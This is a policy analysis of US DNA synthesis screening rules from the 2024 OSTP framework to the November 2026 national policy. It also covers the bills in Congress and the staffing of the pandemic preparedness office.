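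OSTP's grace period explains why the starting date moved from 26 October 2024 to April 2025. Northwestern University's *Federal Framework for Screening the Synthesis of Nucleic Acids*, a web page for the university's researchers, gives the original date and notes the extension.

Two agencies are known to have issued notices before Trump took office. EBRC quotes a 2024 notice from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, that let grantees use funds to buy synthetic nucleic acids or benchtop machines only from sources that follow the framework. The notice's serial number suggests that NIH issued it in the autumn, early in the 2025 fiscal year.

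The other agency, the Energy Department, published two sets of instructions on 22 November 2024, almost four weeks after the deadline. The first, *Implementation of the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), covered grants. It took effect at once and gave officials until 22 December to apply the condition to sequences of 200 nucleotides or more. The 50-nucleotide standard was to follow in October 2026, as in the framework. Grant recipients had to pass the condition on to any partner that might buy DNA with the grant money.

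The second set covered contracts, including those for running the national laboratories. The Department of Energy told its officials to put a new clause in all relevant solicitations and to start negotiating changes to existing contracts within 30 days. The clause reached at least one laboratory, appearing as Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Clause H.49* (2024). The contract page was last revised on 20 February 2025, so the clause may have been added after Biden's order was revoked.

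The Energy Department therefore had a condition in effect for new grants about a month before the revocation, without using the full grace period. It is less clear which other agencies did. The Johns Hopkins center expected the National Science Foundation and the Defense and Agriculture departments to adopt the condition as well, but the only public documents it cites as proof are from NIH and the Energy Department. The center is also inconsistent on its page of answers. It repeats the Biden administration's statement that agencies had met the requirement in one answer, but writes in another that they would release their funding terms "by April 26, 2025".

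### Homeland Security's test framework

Homeland Security's framework for stress-testing sellers' screening was due on the same day as the funding condition. It was the task most likely to show whether the other three were working, because a stress test checks how a seller's system handles difficult cases, while an attestation only records what the company believes about its system.

The October 2024 fact sheet credits the department with "an initial framework with principles for evaluating the effectiveness of screening mechanisms going forward". The White House mentioned no completed tests, and the fact sheet's wording suggests that the framework was an early document. Principles can guide the design of a test, but somebody still has to choose the test cases, recruit the companies and decide what counts as a pass.

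EBRC's January 2025 report supports this reading. It describes sellers as unable to measure how well their screening performed, and it discusses outside audits and stress tests as future possibilities. The consortium had spent most of 2024 talking to sellers and the government, so it would probably have known about a federal testing program already running.

OPPR was due to learn how well screening worked from an annual report that depended on those tests. The order was revoked less than three months after the department's October deadline, when the process had barely begun. A report in that time would have been early and would have had little to cover.

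### The "on schedule" claim

The White House announced in October 2024 that agencies had "completed on schedule each action" the order set for its first year, more than one hundred in all. For the DNA-screening tasks, this claim is fair for the framework and the standards work, allowing for a weekend's delay. It is doubtful for the funding condition and hard to check for Homeland Security's framework.

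The order directed agencies to "establish" the funding condition within 180 days, and an agency can establish a rule that takes effect later. On that reading, the grace period was consistent with the deadline. The order also let agencies act "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law", which gave them some discretion. But the Energy Department did not issue its instructions until about three weeks after the White House had declared the work complete. The department may have made the decision internally before that declaration, but its grant officers had no instruction to apply it.

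The fact sheet says that agencies "will require" compliant purchases, which implies that the condition was not yet in general use. The headline claim was still misleading, because it counted the policy as complete before most researchers had to follow it. Trump revoked the order 96 days before the grace period ended, when many buyers were still free to use any seller.

### Federal buyers and sellers' own word

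The main criticism of the framework is that it covered only buyers spending federal research money. A private company or a self-funded individual could buy from a seller that did no screening, and the seller broke no federal rule by filling the order. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) made this a central point in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025). ARI urged OSTP to support wider coverage and called for Congress to grant clearer authority to regulate DNA synthesis, including benchtop machines.

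Even federally funded laboratories faced uncertainties. Many mix public and private money, and OSTP had not explained whether they could use the private part to buy from a seller that had not attested. The Johns Hopkins center advised them to use only attesting sellers for all purchases. EBRC asked funding agencies to spell out the consequences for grantees who broke the rule, which suggests that the agencies had not yet done so.

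The second weakness was the reliance on sellers' own statements. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) drafted a standard form for these statements, and its *Proposed Data Collection Submitted for Public Comment and Recommendations* (2024) invited comments until 24 September 2024. The CDC estimated the form would take 20 minutes to complete. A company official would sign that "to the best of my knowledge" the company followed the listed practices, and would not have to attach test results. Since sellers had no standard way to measure their own systems, a company could sign honestly and still be wrong about how well its screening worked.

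EBRC accepted self-attestation as a useful first step but wanted outside checks to follow. In June 2025, after Trump had ordered a revision of the framework, *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (Mackelprang, 2025) proposed that, from 1 January 2026, federal grantees buy only from sellers that had passed a third-party assessment of their basic sequence screening.

The best defense of the framework is that the federal government had never before attached a condition to these purchases. The 2010 and 2023 guidance only made recommendations, and EBRC considered the link to federal funds the framework's critical new element. The White House could quickly set terms for its own grants, while a rule for every sale would probably have needed Congress, as ARI's request for clearer authority implies. Biden's order had also suggested attestation, so OSTP was following his instructions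 when it chose that method.

The condition could also affect sales that it did not formally cover. A company that screens orders from universities has little reason to run a separate, unscreened service for everyone else, and OSTP expected other research funders to copy the requirement. Twist Bioscience (2024), a large American DNA manufacturer, signed its attestation on 16 September 2024, more than seven months before the grace period ended. This shows that a major seller was willing to make the promise, but Twist already had experience with screening and a place on EBRC's planning committee. The condition was needed most for sellers that did not screen. It had not been in general force long enough to show whether they would start screening to keep their federally funded customers.

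## What happened to the tasks and the office after revocation?

Revocation ended the AI order's instructions to agencies but left in place most of what they had already issued. OSTP's screening framework lasted another 21 months, until the White House replaced it with a stricter policy on 5 November 2026. OPPR still existed in law because Congress had created it, but its last employees had left by the end of June 2025, and it then had no staff for about a year.

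### What revocation changed in law

An executive order is a president's instruction to agencies, and a later president can revoke it by signing another order. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, along with dozens of Biden's other directives. Revocation releases agencies from unfinished work, but it does not by itself withdraw documents they have already issued or terms they have written into grants and contracts, because those rest on the agencies' own legal powers.

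The effect therefore varied by task. Homeland Security no longer had to develop stress tests for DNA sellers or report on them each year. The lower reporting threshold for biological AI models disappeared, since it existed only in the order's text. OPPR was no longer entitled to the two documents it had been due to receive. But the screening framework was OSTP's own document, and the funding conditions belonged to NIH and the Energy Department, so they stayed in force unless someone withdrew them.

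Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), in which he told his advisers on science, AI and national security to "immediately review" everything agencies had done under the AI order and identify any action that may conflict with the new policy of sustaining American "AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so, and grant whatever exemptions they could in the meantime. The order set no deadline for the review and did not mention biology, DNA or OPPR.

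The screening framework was an unlikely target of the review because it put duties on DNA sellers and their customers, not on AI developers. The review seems to have left it intact. In May 2025 the health department's preparedness agency announced on its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that agencies would "revise or replace" the framework, which would have made little sense if they had already withdrawn it.

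### Executive Order 14292 and the missed deadline

That notice followed Executive Order 14292, which Trump signed on 5 May 2025. The order called for a new version of the framework behind the funding condition. The condition had been in general force for nine days, since the grace period for federally funded buyers ended on 26 April.

Most of Executive Order 14292 is about gain-of-function research, experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. On DNA orders, Trump kept Biden's aim and his wording, "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening. The 2024 framework relied on sellers' own statements that they complied, but the Washington Examiner opinion article *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* notes that Trump told OSTP to add enforcement mechanisms. He also told OSTP to develop a strategy for governing research that receives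 no federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered, according to the Congressional Research Service.

OSTP had 90 days, until 3 August 2025, to revise or replace the framework. It missed the date by 15 months.

In the meantime, researchers still had the old rule, which the government had promised to change. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* said after the deadline passed that nobody could be sure which standards applied. At NIH, at least, the old standards seem to have formally remained in force. A Harvard Medical School summary of the agency's November 2026 guidance describes the requirements in NIH's earlier notice as in effect until the new policy fully replaces them. A university that had stopped checking its DNA suppliers in May 2025 was therefore probably breaking its grant terms, although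 the 2024 framework set out no penalty for that.

The delay also overtook the stricter phase that OSTP had planned for 13 October 2026, 23 days before the replacement appeared.

### The AI Action Plan

Executive Order 14179 had also called for an AI plan within 180 days, and the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. Most of the plan concerns building AI faster, but a short part on biosecurity takes up several ideas from the order Trump had revoked.

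The plan recommended that every institution with federal research funding use DNA suppliers that screen sequences and verify customers, and that the government enforce this rather than rely on voluntary attestation. It asked OSTP to bring government and industry together to develop a way for sellers to share information about possibly fraudulent or malicious customers. It also gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute, a continuing role in testing AI models for national security risks.

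The second proposal went beyond Biden's order. Refusing a suspicious customer does little good if the customer can place the same order with another seller the next day, and under the 2024 framework other sellers had no way to learn of the refusal.

### The November 2026 screening policy

The replacement is the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, also known as NSTM-6. Two sources describe its main terms: *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, and *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from the CITI Program, a company that trains research staff. The table compares the policy with the framework.

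| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | Recipients of federal life-sciences funding | The same |
| Proof that a seller complies | The seller's signed statement | NIST verifies the screening system; the health department lists approved sellers |
| Shortest sequence checked | 200 nucleotides, with 50 planned from October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Manufacturer checks the customer, with sequence checks planned from October 2026 | The machine refuses any job that a verified system has not authorized, with limited offline exceptions |
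| Suspicious orders | Seller reports them | Screening system and seller both report |
| Records | At least three years | At least eight years |
| Penalties for buyers | None specified | Immediate loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility |

The most important change is in the proof required, because a signed statement did not show that a seller's screening worked. Under the new policy, NIST sets the standard, maintains the list of sequences of concern, and tests both the screening systems and the sellers. Biden had assigned the stress testing of sellers to Homeland Security, and OPPR was to receive the results. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to a Chinese summary of coverage in the journal *Science* (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*).

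The penalties are heavy for research policy. The government can treat compliance as a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, which prohibits defrauding the government. One researcher's violation can also count against a whole university. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects the rules to create a lot of work for biosafety officers.

None of this applies to buyers yet. NIH grantees have until 13 July 2027 to switch to approved sellers for DNA and RNA, and until 11 October 2027 for benchtop machines. These deadlines fall 250 and 340 days after the White House issued the policy.

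The timetable depends on NIST, which has to write standards and verify screening systems before sellers can qualify. NTI points out that NIST has these duties only "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy doubted that the money would come. If NIST falls behind, the government will have to postpone the dates or leave researchers with very few approved sellers.

### Gaps in the new policy

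Some of the technical objections concern how a determined person could still evade screening. Esvelt pointed out that they could order many pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides from different companies and join them together. This used to be laborious enough to offer some protection. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) argue in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that new methods of building genomes from short pieces have weakened that protection, so checking gene-length orders is no longer enough on its own. They work at Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that promotes DNA screening, and still welcomed the policy as a big step.

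The same three also warn that AI agents may defeat many current screening procedures unless developers patch them. The 2023 executive order treated screening as a safeguard that works no matter how a customer got a design. That is true only as long as AI cannot help the customer disguise what they are buying. Sentinel Bio's staff say they would put less effort into screening if it became much less reliable.

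Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out two more gaps. The rules for benchtop machines apply to new ones, so the many already in laboratories could still be misused. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buybacks but does not require it. It is also possible to alter a pathogen's DNA without ordering any. Gronvall considers screening necessary but wants more spending on vaccines and hospital readiness, which would also help in a natural outbreak.

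Researchers need a public list of approved sellers to comply, but the list may also help malicious buyers, who can see which companies are missing. Monrad and colleagues want policies to keep enough uncertainty that such buyers cannot easily tell which companies might let an order through. This would matter less if every seller had to screen orders.

### Private buyers and the bills in Congress

The largest gap in screening is orders from private buyers, and the new policy, like the 2024 framework, does not close it. The policy calls for implementation that encourages screening of all orders, but NTI found no mechanism for doing this.

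Esvelt hopes the policy will lead sellers to screen all their customers anyway. A company that serves only private buyers is less likely to do so, because it saves money by not screening and can undercut its competitors. According to the policy's preamble, responsible companies have had to compete with companies that do this. This helps explain why major American DNA manufacturers have endorsed a law covering the whole market, which would impose the same costs on their rivals.

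Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would make screening mandatory, but neither is law. ARI (2026), in a brief for lawmakers, traces the effort to an earlier bill, the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, and to a letter in which five Republicans and five Democrats urged the White House to set mandatory standards. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills into one that applies to every seller, reseller and maker of benchtop machines. It also wants the merged bill to give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules and to have NIST test screening systems against AI-designed sequences.

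Support for mandatory screening and record-keeping in DNA synthesis is unusually broad. An open letter of 3 June 2026 called for both, and its signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according to one of its organizers in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Leaders of DNA manufacturers and former national security officials also signed. A law on DNA sales is convenient for AI companies because it places the duty on others, but that does not make it a bad law.

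The obstacles have more to do with Congress than with open opposition. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists gridlock, limits on jurisdiction and the risk of regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Time is also short, because both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. NTI is already aiming for enactment early in the next Congress.

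Even a universal American law would not apply abroad, a limit Gronvall noted in the current policy, but Hopkins argues that foreign sellers may still adopt American standards to keep access to American customers. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures.

A law would also last longer than a policy, which any administration can rewrite. The federal rules on DNA purchases have already changed twice in under three years, first when Trump revoked the order behind them and again when he replaced the framework.

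### The office loses its staff

OPPR emptied although it had the legal permanence that the screening rules lacked. Accounts of its size under Biden differ. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*, a July 2026 news story, gives a peak of 15 employees in 2024. A former leader of the office, writing in Think Global Health, describes a team of more than 20. Departments can lend staff to OPPR, and the higher figure may include these loaned staff.

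Six of those people were still there when Trump took office. According to the former leader, all six had left by the end of June 2025.

Sources also disagree about whether Trump appointed a director. Several news outlets reported in February 2025 that he had chosen Gerald Parker, a veterinarian and biosecurity expert, and NOTUS still describes Parker as the official appointed to lead the office. The former OPPR leader says this is a mistake because Parker instead became senior director for biosecurity and pandemic response at the National Security Council, and resigned in July 2025. This account is more convincing because it identifies the other job and explains the confusion, although its author is openly critical of the administration. If it is right, the post that Congress created and charged with advising the president on biological threats was empty for nearly a year and a half.

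Parker's resignation left both offices empty a few weeks before the new screening framework was due.

In early July 2026, during an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo and several smaller outbreaks in the United States, the White House put Sara Brenner in charge of OPPR. Brenner, a physician and former Food and Drug Administration (FDA) official, was then a senior counselor to the health secretary and came on loan from the Department of Health and Human Services. A watchdog group, American Oversight (2026), responded by requesting records of her appointment, of meetings OPPR had convened and of the plans guiding the government's response to outbreaks. Rachel Idowu, an epidemiologist, returned to the National Security Council as director of bioresponse at about the time Brenner was appointed. The Society of Environmental Journalists' count of two OPPR employees in 2026 probably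 includes Idowu, although NOTUS reports that she works at the council.

The White House disputes that the work stopped. A spokesperson told NOTUS that the National Security Council, the Homeland Security Council and the Domestic Policy Council were "together handling pandemic preparedness functions" with the agencies. This arrangement has some logic, since the councils can already bring departments together and OPPR has no power to overrule anyone. But the law gives the job to one office, whose director is accountable for it. A former White House official told NOTUS that OPPR could not function as "an army of one".

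The new research policy of July 2026 requires agencies to report on high-risk research each year to OSTP, the national security adviser and the White House budget office, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of biology societies. OPPR is not among the recipients, though it was to receive the annual report on DNA screening under Biden.

### Did missing staff cause the missed deadlines?

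One former official told NOTUS that the policies due under Executive Order 14292 were late because the people working on them at the National Security Council and OSTP "keep turning over". Several former officials recalled that OPPR had played an important part in finishing policy on biological threats under Biden. Their accounts are the clearest sign that the office did more than its formal role suggested, though they did not say which policies they meant.

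The dates fit this explanation. The council's biosecurity staff had left by the time the screening framework was due. The research policy, due a month later, was also more than ten months late. Under Biden, OSTP missed its deadline for the 2024 framework by only a weekend.

But OSTP, not OPPR, was responsible for both late policies, so vacancies at OPPR can explain only part of the delay. The task had also become harder. OSTP finished quickly in 2024 partly because it accepted sellers' own statements and left verification for later, whereas the 2026 policy required agreement on federal testing, a public list of sellers and penalties. Even a full staff would probably have needed more than ninety days for that. Fifteen months is harder to justify, and turnover plausibly explains much of the difference.

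Brenner's arrival is unlikely to explain the release of the research policy. The policy came out in July 2026, the same month Brenner arrived, so work on it must have been almost complete by then. The White House had also described Brenner's job as helping with outbreaks.

By August 2026, fear that AI could enable biological attacks had led the administration to start reviving biosecurity work it had earlier cut, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*. OPPR remained fragile, however. At about the start of December, the health secretary made Brenner acting head of the FDA, according to *Kennedy appoints ‘MAHA mom’ to top FDA post* from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease center. It is unclear who, if anyone, now leads the pandemic office.
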